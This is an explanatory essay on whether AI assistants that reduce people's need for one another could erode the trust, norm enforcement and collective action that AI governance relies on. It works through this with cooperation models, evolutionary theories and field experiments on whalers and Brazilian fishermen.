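# Would AI that makes people need each other less weaken the cooperation that governs AI?

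## What is the worry, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

People are interdependent when what happens to one affects how well another does. Interdependence is positive when people gain together, like two fishermen who own one boat, and negative when one person's gain is the other's loss, like two applicants for one job. People get income, help, advice, protection and company from one another, and needing these things gives them a reason to keep promises, put up with each other's faults and do their share. AI can now supply some of these things. If people come to need one another less, they may cooperate less, and some of the cooperation they lose could be the kind that keeps AI under control. AI governance, in the broad sense, is the laws, oversight bodies, professional norms, public pressure and international agreements that constrain how companies and states build and use AI,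 and people have to make all of them work.

A small example comes from interviews that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, held with its engineers and researchers about their work (Anthropic, 2025). One estimated that Claude had cut their own dependence on teammates for help "by 80%". The last 20% "is crucial", this person said, and they still talk to somebody about it. Another employee liked working with people and found it sad to "need" them less. Nobody here has done anything wrong, and people's questions probably get answered faster than before.

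The philosopher Dan Williams states the general worry behind such cases in *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, a short talk for a general audience. He expects the largest effects of advanced AI to come from superintelligent tools (tools far smarter than the smartest human) that "serve human interests too well" and so reduce people's need for each other. He argues that people tend to imagine advanced AI badly, either as one more technology that will worsen familiar problems such as misinformation, lost privacy and biased decisions, or as an alien species that threatens human survival. He calls his own account speculative and warns against expecting much rigour, but adds that it is what he genuinely thinks.

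This worry applies even to well-engineered AI assistants that do exactly what their users want. Much of AI safety research instead concerns systems that do things their makers or users did not want. Here, any harm would come from millions of people each making a sensible choice. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, similarly describes "enfeeblement", the slow loss of human ability and agency through overdependence on AI, as growing through "the accumulation of individually rational choices".

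Getting from there to the governance of AI takes several steps, and it is easy to slide over them. Written out separately, they are:

1. AI supplies what people now get from each other.
2. People's stake in one another falls as a result.
3. A lower stake weakens trust, the enforcement of shared rules, and collective action.
4. Governing AI needs these three.
5. Nothing else replaces them in time.

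All five have to hold. Someone who gave each link an 80% chance, granted the ones before it, would give the whole chain about 33%. (That sum is a bit unfair to the argument, because the links come in degrees. Stakes could fall by a third and trust by a twentieth, and it would be hard to say whether the third link had held or broken.)

### What AI can already stand in for

At the end of 2026, the first link is still an open question. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2 December) describes personal assistants that take on continuing responsibilities and look for ways to help before the user asks. A dot can notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or watch several websites for an apartment that suits its user. Each dot runs all the time on its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*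 (2026), which covered their unveiling at the end of September. About nine weeks later, they were on sale worldwide in a cheaper subscription. At least two very large companies are competing to sell this kind of help, since Meta has a rival assistant, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

One of OpenAI's own examples illustrates the core of the worry. The user is organising a volunteer event, and the dot spots a scheduling conflict and helps to rearrange the shifts. Without it, somebody would have had to phone the volunteers. Those calls are a chore, but they also show the organiser who will turn up at short notice, and show the volunteers that the organiser remembers favours.

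Anecdotally, advice between friends and relatives is moving in the same direction. naTemat's *Koniec z "telefonem do przyjaciela". Dlaczego wolimy prosić o radę sztuczną inteligencję?*, a Polish article on the end of "phoning a friend", describes how people who once called a friend after a failed date, or their mother about a stained blouse, now open a chat window. Konrad Maj, a social psychologist whom the article quotes, thinks people increasingly ask what they need another person for.

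In *Let Me Google that For You*, Littlejohn describes a phone call that is harder to interpret. He had called his father, a financial adviser, with a tax question, and remarked halfway through that ChatGPT could probably have answered it. His father didn't know the answer, so he asked ChatGPT while his son waited. They spent the rest of the call talking about the human need for human help. That they kept talking after ChatGPT had answered the question suggests that a request for help is sometimes an excuse to call. It is less clear whether people will keep calling once they no longer need the help.

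*varieties of doom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the first link to its limit. It argues that AI could perform people's social and emotional roles as well as their practical ones, and that at full strength it might satisfy every human desire at least as well as another person could. The worry about cooperation requires less than that. For the Anthropic employee, the question is whether the remaining 20% of help is enough to maintain the relationships that all of it used to support.

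### From less help to a smaller stake

A person's stake in someone else is how much their own prospects improve when that other person does well. It depends partly on how difficult or expensive it would be to replace what the other person provides.

Suppose only one programmer in an office understands the billing code. If she quit, the man at the next desk would spend three weeks working it out, so he has a selfish reason to want her healthy, well treated and inclined to stay. Now he gets an AI that can explain the code in an afternoon. He may like her as much as before, but he has lost a reason to look out for her that didn't depend on liking her. This is an example of the second link. The size of the effect depends on what else ties the two together. If they share a bonus or are married, the AI changes very little.

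People could also drift apart because their tastes change, which has nothing to do with replacement cost. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) points out that AI can offer affirmation without the demands, disagreement and compromise of human company, and that human relationships may then start to feel like too much effort. Sherry Turkle makes a similar observation, quoted in Hayes's *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are* (2026): "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver." But *Alignment Myopia* also describes effects in the other direction. Someone who rehearses a difficult conversation with an AI may go into the real one with more confidence, and using AI this way could strengthen their ties.

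People can have less at stake with those they know and still depend heavily on others. Personal dependence means relying on particular known people, such as kin, neighbours or colleagues. Impersonal dependence means relying on strangers through markets, firms and the state. Someone who takes a question to Claude instead of a teammate is relying on a company, its data centres and the power stations that supply them instead of on someone they know. People in rich countries made similar changes long before AI, when they bought insurance instead of counting on cousins, and societies where people rely least on their neighbours often trust strangers most. This is the most awkward fact for the whole argument, because if AI only continues that shift, it may do no harm to trust, or even some good.

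AI might differ from insurance, though. People with insurance still depend on one another, because thousands of strangers pay into the fund that covers their claims, and each member has a stake in the others staying solvent and honest. An AI that can replace a cousin's help may also replace strangers such as the insurance clerk, the tax adviser and the tutor, leaving people dependent on the few companies that run the models. So a defender of the worry probably has to show that AI reduces both personal dependence and dependence on strangers, because societies have often survived the loss of the first.

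### Trust, enforcement and collective action

Generalised trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, are trustworthy. It lets someone hand a phone to a passer-by and ask for a photograph. It matters in AI governance because hardly anyone can check whether a new model is safe to release, so the public has to trust testers it will never meet. If half the country dismisses a safety institute's findings, the institute will struggle to get a law passed based on them.

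Norm enforcement means accepting some unpleasantness or harm to oneself to criticise, report, exclude or punish someone who breaks a shared rule. An everyday example is asking a man in the quiet carriage to end his phone call and getting a dirty look. At an AI company, an engineer might risk her job by telling a regulator that her employer skipped the safety tests it had promised.

Collective action is joint effort for a benefit that each person would enjoy even without contributing. For example, neighbours who clear a shared drain before the rains also help the households that didn't join in, and citizens who campaign for an AI safety law are also trying to protect people who don't campaign.

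A lower stake may not weaken all three. Enforcement is the doubtful case, because needing people also discourages reporting them. An engineer who depends on her colleagues for advice, references and friendship has more to lose by reporting them than one who gets her advice from a machine. A smaller stake would give her less reason to care what her company does to other people, but also less reason to fear her colleagues' disapproval, and theory alone can't settle which effect is stronger.

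There is little direct evidence on AI so far. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) proposes that as AI companions take up a larger share of people's relationships, people may become less aware of others' suffering and so less motivated to help. This is a reasonable conjecture rather than a measured effect. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review, lists the displacement of real-world relationships and weaker community cohesion among the possible effects that recur in the literature, but it also lists "limited empirical evidence" on that subject as a research gap. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) concludes that AI neither consistently erodes nor consistently strengthens cooperation, and that the outcome depends on people's behaviour and the organisations and institutions around them. That finding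 should lower confidence in a simple story of decline, but it comes from research on cooperation between humans and AI, which may reveal little about how people treat each other after ten years of needing each other less.

Some people expect the opposite effect. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records two speakers who think AI could redesign online platforms for cooperation and empathy, partly by finding what people have in common and bringing them together. It also records a pessimist who points out that automating service jobs removes the small human encounters that came with them. Both could be right, since an AI might introduce people to each other and still leave them with less reason to help each other.

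### Losing the will and losing the power

The fourth link, from these capacities to AI governance, is easy to confuse with a related argument about leverage. Leverage is power over others that comes from being able to withhold something they need. Workers have it when they can strike. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy and the state as AI replaces their labour and thinking. In an interview that Wilbin summarises, David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, argues that liberal democracy arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. On this view, states that stop needing citizens would have less reason to listen to them.

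The worry about interdependence is about whether citizens are willing to act together, which is different from whether they have leverage over a government or a company. Either can disappear without the other. Dockworkers whose port has just automated its cranes may be as loyal to each other as ever but have no labour left to withhold. The technicians who keep a country's data centres running could shut them down by striking, but they won't try if none of them believes the others will join. AI could cause both losses at once, but they need different remedies. A law that guarantees people a say may make up for lost leverage, but it does little if people aren't willing to use it.

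Some parts of AI governance depend less than others on people's willingness to cooperate. An inspector with a salary and a legal right of entry can do much of the job even in a town where neighbours don't know each other. But someone still has to vote for the inspector's budget, and often someone inside the company has to tell the inspector where to look.

### Whether anything replaces them in time

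Even if the first four links hold, people may find other grounds for cooperating, such as stronger laws or a shared fear of AI itself. They may also deliberately recreate the contact they used to have because they needed each other. Anthropic has already done a little of this. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’* that Fiona Fung, who leads the engineers behind the company's coding agent, noticed that her team was working with agents so much that the job could feel lonely. The company started holding hackathons and pair-programming lunches, where employees watch how a colleague uses the tools. Fung judged both a success and said she learned something every time she watched someone work.

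The case is encouraging, but it was an easy one because the people affected were in one organisation, a manager noticed the change, and the employer had a commercial reason to pay for lunch. A town whose residents have stopped asking each other for favours has no manager to notice, and the loss may not become apparent until they need to organise against something. Speed also matters. OpenAI's assistants went from a conference presentation to a mass-market subscription in about nine weeks, and few legislatures or neighbourhood associations can do much in that time.

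## Why would needing other people make someone cooperate with them?

It seems obvious that people cooperate more when they need each other. AI's effect on cooperation is harder to predict, because AI is more likely to reduce that need than to end it, and the effect of reducing it depends on exactly how the need gives someone a reason to cooperate. Biologists and economists have modelled this in several ways, and a substitute for other people has a different effect in each model.

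### The price of a favour

Take a café owner whose delivery van keeps breaking down, and the only mechanic in town who can keep it running. The mechanic hurts his back. Driving him to his appointments would cost her some time and do him a lot of good. According to Stewart, Pilgrim and Raihani (2024), in *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict*, help of this kind pays when

sB > C

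where C is what the help costs the helper, B is what the other person gains, and s is the helper's stake, measured here as the share of his gain that eventually comes back to her. Say s = 0.4, B = 10 and C = 2. His recovery is then worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to her, twice what the driving costs, so she drives him. Now she gets an AI that can talk her through most repairs. If it takes away a quarter of her stake, s falls to 0.3, the help is still worth 3, and she still drives him. At s = 0.2 she breaks even. Once the substitute removes more than half of her original stake, she stops.

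So people in a town could come to need each other much less before anyone behaved differently, and then much of the helping could stop quite fast. The favours most at risk are those that burden the helper nearly as much as they benefit the other person, such as giving up a Saturday to help someone move house. Calling an ambulance for a stranger takes almost no effort and may save a life, so even a tiny stake in the stranger's welfare is enough reason to do it.

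The rule is modelled on Hamilton's rule, which biologists use for relatives and which has genetic relatedness in place of stake. Unlike relatedness, stake can change. Stewart and colleagues give the example of two footballers who play for the same club but different countries, and who each want the other to play well until their countries meet. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) points out that stake can also be one-sided. The café owner may need the mechanic far more than he needs her. She gains because he is back at work, even if he never returns the favour or learns who did it.

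Her stake would fall if a second mechanic opened a garage across the road, because the first would be easier to replace. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, works out by how much. Suppose two friends swap favours. The giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 5 from each favour, so every round leaves both of them 4 better off. The arrangement has a 90% chance of surviving from one round to the next, so it lasts ten rounds on average and is worth 40. One friend runs into money trouble and may have to leave town, and the other could secretly raise the chance that he stays by five percentage points. If nobody could take his place, helping him is worth up to 0.05 × 40 = 2. If a replacement would turn up with probability f, helping is worth only up to 2 × (1 − f), which is 1 when f is 50% and 0.2 when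 f is 90%.

People do seem to behave roughly like this. In experiments that Barclay ran with Pleasant, participants could pay anonymously to help a partner. They were more willing to pay when the help kept a cooperative partner in the game than when it only raised that partner's earnings. They were less willing when a good alternative partner was available than when the only alternative was bad or there was none. Anonymity ruled out helping for the sake of appearances. The result about bad alternatives suggests that an AI that gives poor advice about vans should leave the mechanic's position much as it was.

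### Rivals, and monkeys with too much banana

Between rivals, such as two applicants for one job, the stake is negative, and by the same arithmetic, harming the other person can be worthwhile. With s = −0.3, someone gains 3 when a rival loses 10, so giving up 2 to cause that loss leaves them 1 ahead. Stewart and colleagues call this spiteful conflict and link it to scarcity. They cite an experiment in which herders who lived with persistent scarcity were twice as likely as others to destroy a partner's earnings for no gain of their own.

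An AI that substitutes for other people may remove reasons to fight along with reasons to help. Two trainees who compete for a busy supervisor's time stop being rivals if each gets a patient AI tutor, but they become fiercer rivals if the firm then decides it needs only one trainee. It is hard to say in general which effect is stronger. Captive animals provide a rough comparison, because daily feeding by keepers leaves them with less to fight over and less need of each other. Lemurs, orangutans and chimpanzees, whose mothers raise their young without regular helpers, tend to be more tolerant around food in captivity than in the wild. Marmosets, small Brazilian monkeys that raise infants as a group, may be less tolerant in captivity. *Higher social tolerance in wild versus captive common marmosets* (De Oliveira Terceiro, Arruda and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which 25 wild and 23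 captive marmosets were given pieces of banana. The wild ones shared more and ate side by side more often.

The study is small and included only two wild groups. In its main statistical models, whether an animal lived in the wild or in captivity had no significant effect by itself, only in combination with the animal's sex or breeding status. If the pattern is real, abundance makes some species more tolerant and others less, depending on how much their members needed each other to begin with. If the same holds for people, the closest working partnerships and families would be at more risk than loose acquaintances.

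People also have to notice a stake before it can motivate them, and they often misjudge it. Stewart and colleagues describe "win–win denial", a tendency to see another person's gain as one's own loss when it isn't. They think people are least certain about how their actions affect those they never meet, such as people linked to them through supply chains. This makes it harder for impersonal dependence to replace personal dependence as a reason to cooperate. A man who asks an AI about his van relies on thousands of technicians and power workers, but nothing in the experience reminds him of them.

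### When leaving costs little

Having a stake in another person's welfare explains why people give help that nobody returns. But much cooperation is a bargain that either side could cheat on, and people who need their partner have a reason not to cheat because they could lose that partner.

Suppose two freelance translators check each other's drafts every week. If both do it properly, each gets a payoff of R = 3 that week. If one has her own draft checked but barely glances at the other's, she gets T = 5 that week. Her partner then refuses to swap ever again, so from the next week on she gets her outside option, V, the weekly payoff she can get without him. A number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much next week's payoff counts today. It is low for people who are impatient or may not meet again.

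Cooperating for good is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth T now and V in every later week, or T + δV/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δV/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δV, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − V)

With T = 5 and R = 3, the condition tightens quickly as the outside option improves. If δ is purely the chance that there will be another week, it also translates into how long the two must expect the arrangement to last:

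| Outside option V | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | Expected length needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 weeks |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 weeks |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 5 weeks |
| 3 | none below 1 | no finite length |

At V = 3, a translator who cheats loses nothing by being dropped, so any translator who is less than perfectly patient will cheat. An AI that checks drafts nearly as well as a colleague moves translators down this table even if they never use it, because having the option reduces what they would lose by being dropped.

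However, AI may also make cooperation itself more productive, which favours the optimists. If it adds one point to every payoff, so that T = 6, R = 4 and V = 2, the threshold stays at 2/4 = 0.5. If it helps only people who work together, raising R to 4 and leaving the other payoffs unchanged, the threshold drops to 0.25. In this model, the danger comes from AI that helps people more when they are apart than when they work together.

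The calculation also assumes that nobody else hears about the cheating. In real life other translators would, and some would refuse to work with her. Barclay's model covers this case too, and finds that easy replacement usually increases the help people give in public while reducing the help they give in secret. Public help increases because people who may soon need a new partner benefit from looking like good ones.

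That consolation depends on the replacement being a person. Unreliable people have a harder time finding a new human partner, but an AI serves any subscriber, including one who has just let a friend down. Barclay did not model this case, but a small change to the equations covers it. Suppose a machine as useful as the partner can stand in with probability f, whether the partner simply left or walked out in disgust. The value of helping is then multiplied by 1 − f, whether or not anyone is watching.

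### How a market can destroy useful favours

In the translators' case, the outside option is fixed. In *Reciprocal Exchange* (Kranton, 1996), it depends on what everyone else does, which has stranger consequences.

Each person in the model produces one good and wants different goods at different times. Some people exchange favours in pairs. The two partners know each other well, and each supplies the other on request, without money, trusting the other to do the same later. Everyone else buys goods with money in a market, where they first have to find a seller. People in pairs avoid that search but have less variety to choose from.

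Producing something for a partner takes more effort on some days than on others, so the two need an understanding of how much effort each can reasonably ask of the other. Anyone who refuses a reasonable request loses the partner for good and has to use the market instead. Refusing is most tempting when the request takes a lot of effort and the partner has nothing to offer in return. Even then, a person will help if the future value of the relationship, minus the effort of helping today, is at least as great as the value of using the market. For example, if the relationship is worth 50 and the market is worth 30, people will help when the effort is 20 or less.

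When more people join the market, buyers and sellers find each other faster, so the market is worth more. If its value rises to 40, the limit falls to 10, and the partners start refusing each other's more troublesome requests. They stop driving each other to the airport at four in the morning before they stop watering each other's plants. Losing these favours makes the relationship worth less than 50, which lowers the limit again. If people's needs are varied enough, there is a market size beyond which a pair can't enforce any favours at all.

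Kranton then has each new generation choose whichever system had just served people better. This creates a tipping point. If the market starts out small, newcomers pair up, buyers and sellers become harder to find in the market, and the pairs hold together even better. If it starts out large, newcomers go to the market, and in the end nobody swaps favours.

People can end up with the worse system. Suppose that everyone would get 10 if all swapped favours and 8 if all used the market. If the market starts out large, they still end up with 8, because each newcomer correctly sees that a partner who can turn to so many traders has too little to lose by being unreliable. Kranton proves that this happens for a range of preferences, where people's needs overlap enough to make swapping the better system but not enough to hold pairs together at every market size.

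The mutual need that supports cooperation can also protect a bad system. In Kranton's example, people in Cairo used personal connections to find jobs, credit and subsidised goods because these were so hard to get as an anonymous customer. They were hard to get partly because so many others used connections. People without the right friends could find goods such as soap sold out.

Kranton illustrates the destruction of reciprocity with the !Kung of the Kalahari, drawing on the archaeologist John Yellen's description of them. When Botswana's government encouraged trade with them, they began to accumulate goods instead of relying on gifts. They moved their hearths indoors, and their huts no longer faced one another. This case is a weak test because new goods, farming and a government all arrived at about the same time. The spread of microfinance to villages where people had been lending to each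 other is a better test.

An AI assistant is a bit like a market with almost no searching and enormous variety, but it is worse for favours because it works well for its first user. Kranton's market gets better as people join it, so it has to grow before it can threaten anybody's friendships. However, Kranton expected favours to last longer in networks than in isolated pairs, because someone who cheats one member may also lose their relationships with the others.

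### Who bothers to enforce a rule

Keeping one's own side of a bargain is one thing, and making other people keep theirs is another. A simple way to write a selfish person's decision is that she enforces a rule when

q(1 − a)h > c

Here h is what she would lose if the rule collapsed, a is the share of that loss a substitute would offset, q is the chance that her stepping in saves the rule, and c is what she gives up by stepping in.

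Suppose the translators belong to an online forum where anyone who asks questions is also expected to answer them. One man only asks. A member who calls him out can expect an unpleasant argument, which she would give up three hours to avoid, so c = 3. If the rule broke down and the forum collapsed, she would lose help worth 100 hours a year. She thinks there is a 5% chance that her speaking up will decide whether that happens. Without a substitute for the forum, speaking up saves her an expected 0.05 × 100 = 5 hours, which is more than 3, so she does it. If an AI could replace 60% of the lost help, the expected saving falls to 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 2 hours, and she stays silent. She speaks up only if a, the share of the help that the AI could replace, is below 0.4.

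If 200 members have as much to lose as she does, her intervention would still be worth 400 hours to the forum, even after the AI has reduced everyone's losses. The forum would still benefit greatly from having the rule enforced, but she would no longer gain enough to make enforcing it worthwhile for her.

AI may also reduce what she loses by speaking up. Suppose the argument itself takes only one of her three hours, and the other two stand for the goodwill she would lose from members who like the man. If the AI also makes up for 60% of that goodwill, c falls to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, which is less than 2, so she speaks up after all. She now goes quiet only when the AI makes up for more than two thirds of her losses. But as long as AI replaces the goodwill and the forum's benefits equally well, it can only delay her silence, not turn someone who already kept quiet into an enforcer. That would require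 AI to replace people's goodwill better than it replaces what the rule protects.

This may well describe the engineer who could report her AI company for skipping safety tests. Getting advice from a machine lowers c, but the machine can't protect her if a dangerous model is released, so she becomes more likely to report the company. This calculation covers only part of her situation, since she still needs a salary and references, which AI doesn't supply. And q depends on whether regulators, journalists and voters are willing to act on her report.

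In *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* (Arai, Tooby and Cosmides, 2022), 519 people in the United States and 520 in Japan played a game in which they could trust a partner, repay trust and punish those who didn't repay it. Participants who thought that people around them had many chances to form new relationships repaid more and punished less. The game also included a cue about switching partners, which participants noticed, but their behaviour correlated with their view of everyday life rather than with the cue. This correlation can't show what would happen if people's options changed, but it fits the idea that people who can leave have little reason to reform a cheat. The extra generosity also makes sense, as long as the alternatives are people, because people choose whom they deal with.

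### The interdependence hypothesis and its rivals

The explanations so far assume that people calculate what they gain by cooperating. But people also have cooperative feelings, and one well-known evolutionary explanation is that these feelings first arose because people needed each other. Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012) call this the interdependence hypothesis in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*.

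In the first step, early humans came to depend on finding food together. A person could catch a hare alone but needed a partner to bring down a stag. Someone who can't eat without partners has a reason to keep them alive and well even between hunts, which is an example of the stake rule. Foragers could also choose whom to hunt with, so people who took too much of the meat or didn't do their part lost partners. In the second step, groups grew and competed with each other. People now had to work with group members they barely knew, and they turned their expectations of a hunting partner into conventions, norms and institutions that applied to everyone in the group.

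The support comes largely from experiments that compare children with apes. In one experiment, two individuals had to pull a board together to get the food on it. When the food lay in a single pile, the dominant chimpanzee often took everything and cooperation broke down over repeated trials, while pairs of three-year-olds had no such trouble. In another, three-year-olds shared more equally when they had earned the food by working together than when they had worked separately or not at all, but working together made no difference to how chimpanzees shared. These results show that joint work has a special effect on human children, but no experiment can test whether hunting and gathering together produced that effect.

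There are other explanations for human cooperation. One is based on kin selection, the evolution of help for relatives who share the helper's genes. Early humans lived in small bands made up mostly of relatives and familiar people, so helping whoever was nearby usually had an evolutionary benefit. On this view, modern kindness to strangers comes from the same instinct, applied to people it didn't evolve for. A second explanation is cooperative breeding. Human mothers, unlike other ape mothers, hand their babies to fathers, grandparents and others, so babies who could win over several carers did better. A third is cultural group selection, in which groups with norms that favoured cooperation outcompeted other groups. Tomasello and colleagues accept that something like this happened, but argue that it explains which norms spread without explaining how people became able to have norms at all.

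Babies point at things and share attention years before they could help on a hunt. In *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017) concede that cooperative breeding exposed a gap in their own account, which had explained these early behaviours inadequately by saying that useful skills take time to develop. They also think that charming one's carers is too simple a task to explain laws and institutions, so they combine the two accounts, proposing that shared childcare freed mothers to find food, which then supported the helpers. As de Oliveira Terceiro and colleagues observe, both accounts make interdependence the driving force, though they differ over what people needed each other for.

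These theories of how cooperation evolved don't by themselves imply that AI would weaken it. If kindness to strangers is a misfiring instinct, it never depended on present need, and AI shouldn't remove it. If cooperation evolved mostly through cultural group selection, its norms should last as long as people go on copying them. Even if the interdependence hypothesis is entirely correct, motives that evolved over hundreds of thousands of years won't disappear in one generation because need has declined. For AI to weaken cooperation by reducing need, people would have to adjust their cooperation to need within a lifetime. The experiments by Barclay and Pleasant are some evidence that people do this.

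Tomasello and colleagues briefly mention a case that counts against the worry that people will cooperate less if they need each other less. Present-day hunter-gatherers collaborate only loosely when they hunt, probably because projectile weapons let one person kill what used to take a group. Yet hunters still carry the meat home and share it. Perhaps norms had replaced need as the reason for sharing by then. Or perhaps enough need remained, since even a hunter with a good bow has bad weeks and needs food from others. If the second explanation is right, AI's effect on cooperation depends largely on whether people still have times when they need each other's help.

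### What the formulas leave out

Real relationships mix these mechanisms. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* describes long-term relationships among animals as involving some response to cheating, some stake in a partner's survival and some freedom to switch partners. People also have motives that are not in any of the equations above.

Affection is the most obvious. Friends don't keep track of who owes whom, and they may not need to. *Social bond dynamics and the evolution of helping* (Leimar and Bshary, 2024) finds that help between bonded partners can persist in evolution even when reciprocity is neither immediate nor very strict, provided social circles are fairly small. Barclay and colleagues argue that how much someone values another person follows their stake in that person, but imperfectly. Suppose the café owner has come over the years to value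 the mechanic's welfare half as much as her own. She will keep driving him to his appointments after her AI has cut her stake to 0.1, because 0.5 × 10 is still more than 2. But if need brought them together, she may never get to know the next mechanic well enough to care about him.

People also learn whom they can trust by seeing who helps. Among the Martu, Aboriginal hunters in Australia's Western Desert, the best women hunters give away the largest share of their catch. They say they get back *pukurrpa*, the happiness and trust of living in a close group. Barclay and colleagues explain this generosity as a signal, because only someone who values the others, and so means to repay their trust, would find it worthwhile to give away so much. If an AI lets someone help with almost no effort or sacrifice, or arranges the help on their behalf, the recipient still gets help but learns much less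 about the person who sent it.

Identity and conscience also lead people to cooperate. Tomasello and colleagues point out that people feel pride or shame over what other members of their group do, as if they had done it themselves, and that three-year-olds object when someone breaks the rules of a game. They describe guilt as a punishment people inflict on themselves, which saves others from having to do it. On the translators' forum, guilt could be enough to make the member speak up. If keeping quiet would bother her as much as two unpleasant hours, she has 2 + 2 = 4 in favor of speaking up and 3 against, so she enforces the rule even with the AI to fall back on.

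If needing other people less does weaken cooperation, habit would probably delay the effect. Someone who has returned favours for thirty years is unlikely to stop in the year she starts using an AI assistant. Her daughter, who is learning what to expect of people while an assistant already does much of what neighbours used to do, may form different habits. If so, cooperation could hold steady for the first few years of widespread AI use whether or not AI eventually weakens it.

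## Do people who depend on each other for a living cooperate more?

If needing other people builds cooperative habits, then communities that have long worked together should behave differently from communities where each household works alone. Researchers have compared such communities on several continents, mostly through simple games played for real money. The games are anonymous, so they can partly separate people who share because they want to from those who share because their neighbours are watching.

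### Whalers, gardeners and fishermen

In Lamalera, a whaling community in Indonesia, people live off hunts that take large crews of unrelated men. Machiguenga families in the Peruvian Amazon clear and plant their own gardens and can get by with almost no help from other families. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, had people in both places and in 13 other small-scale societies play the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum worth at least a day's wages with an anonymous partner. If the partner accepts, each takes the proposed share. If not, neither gets anything. Each pair plays only once, so a generous player can't expect to be repaid. The whalers offered 57% on average and the Machiguenga 26%. University students usually offer 40% to 45%.

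The researchers also ranked the societies by how much people's economic lives depended on cooperating with anyone outside the immediate family. They did this subjectively, by standing in a line and swapping places with their neighbours until nobody needed to move. Each step up the seven-step scale went with an average offer about two percentage points higher. The ranking and a measure of how much each society relied on markets together accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers between societies.

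Some cases don't fit, such as the Achuar and the Quichua of Conambo, in Ecuador, who live side by side and often intermarry. Both are at the bottom of the ranking, and neither relies much on markets. Yet the Achuar offered 43% and the Quichua only 25%, so something else must explain most of the gap.

The whalers may also be less generous in situations that don't remind them of sharing a large catch. After a real hunt, one person carefully divides the catch into fixed portions for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others. The players in Lamalera split packs of cigarettes worth about ten days' wages, and Henrich and colleagues suggest that this may have felt like dividing a whale. If so, the players were applying a familiar rule for sharing.

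A comparison within one trade avoids some of these problems. *Ode to the Sea* (Gneezy, Leibbrandt and List, 2014) covers 321 people who fish for a living in a poor region of Brazil. Those who fish at sea have to work in crews of two to eight because of the waves, currents and heavy nets. Those who fish on a lake about 50 kilometres away use light equipment in one-person boats. The two groups earn about the same. When a sea crew pulls in its net, it is hard to tell if one member is pulling less than the others, so crews have good reason to develop norms against slacking. All the games in the table were anonymous, and participants played each one once.

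| What the researchers measured | Lake, working alone | Sea, working in crews |
|---|---|---|
| Share of their money that players entrusted to a partner | 28.7% | 40% |
| Share of the entrusted money that partners returned | 32.6% | 43.5% |
| Average offer in the ultimatum game | 27.9% | 39.8% |
| Lowest offer that players would accept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Contribution to a pot shared by three players | 35.4% | 41.8% |
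| Donation to an orphanage outside the community | 38.3% | 45.7% |
| Players who chose a joint venture over a safe payoff | 31.9% | 50% |

The first row measures trust. A player could entrust money to a partner, the experimenters tripled it, and the partner decided how much to give back. The sea fishermen trusted more than the lake fishermen, and on average they gained by it, getting back 1.3 points for each point they entrusted. At the lake, each point brought back slightly less than one on average.

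The shared pot is a small case of collective action, because each contribution helped the group but cost the contributor money. In the joint venture, by contrast, cooperating paid off if the partner cooperated too. Each player then earned ten points, compared with a guaranteed seven for the safe option and nothing for choosing the venture alone. Sea fishermen took no more risks than lake fishermen in a separate lottery, so they probably chose the venture because they expected their partners to join in.

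### Did the work make them cooperative?

An alternative explanation is that cooperative people choose to fish at sea and loners choose the lake. Gneezy and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. They met no fishermen who had switched from one to the other, and participants had lived in their village for 28 years on average. About a fifth of the lake fishermen had moved to their village after they started fishing, but excluding everyone who had done so barely changed the results. The lake fishermen who left or quit over the next four years also didn't differ significantly from those who stayed. It remains possible that more cooperative families settled by the sea generations ago and raised their children to cooperate.

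The researchers also checked whether the sea villages were just friendlier places. In 2012 they went back and gave the donation game to 54 women who didn't fish, from both kinds of village. Women at the sea gave 24% and women at the lake 27%, a difference that could easily be chance. This supports the idea that the work itself made the sea fishermen more cooperative, though a sample of 54 could miss a modest difference between the villages. Related research on the same villages also suggests that the work affects behavior, because lake fishermen are keener than sea fishermen to compete as individuals and this difference emerges only with work experience.

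The fishermen's norms apparently didn't reach the women in their own villages, which is some evidence against the idea that cooperation learned at work improves a whole society. If that is typical, losing the need for colleagues would mostly affect the people who used to have colleagues.

The study has other weaknesses. Only three of its eleven villages were at the sea, so anything unusual about those three could be mistaken for an effect of crew fishing. The sea fishermen played all the games in one session, while the lake fishermen played them in two sessions months apart, in a different order. About a quarter of the lake participants were women, while almost none of the sea participants were. Adjusting for sex, age, education and income shrinks the gap on a combined measure of cooperation from about eight percentage points to about six. That is still noticeable, but much smaller than the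 gap between the whalers and the Machiguenga.

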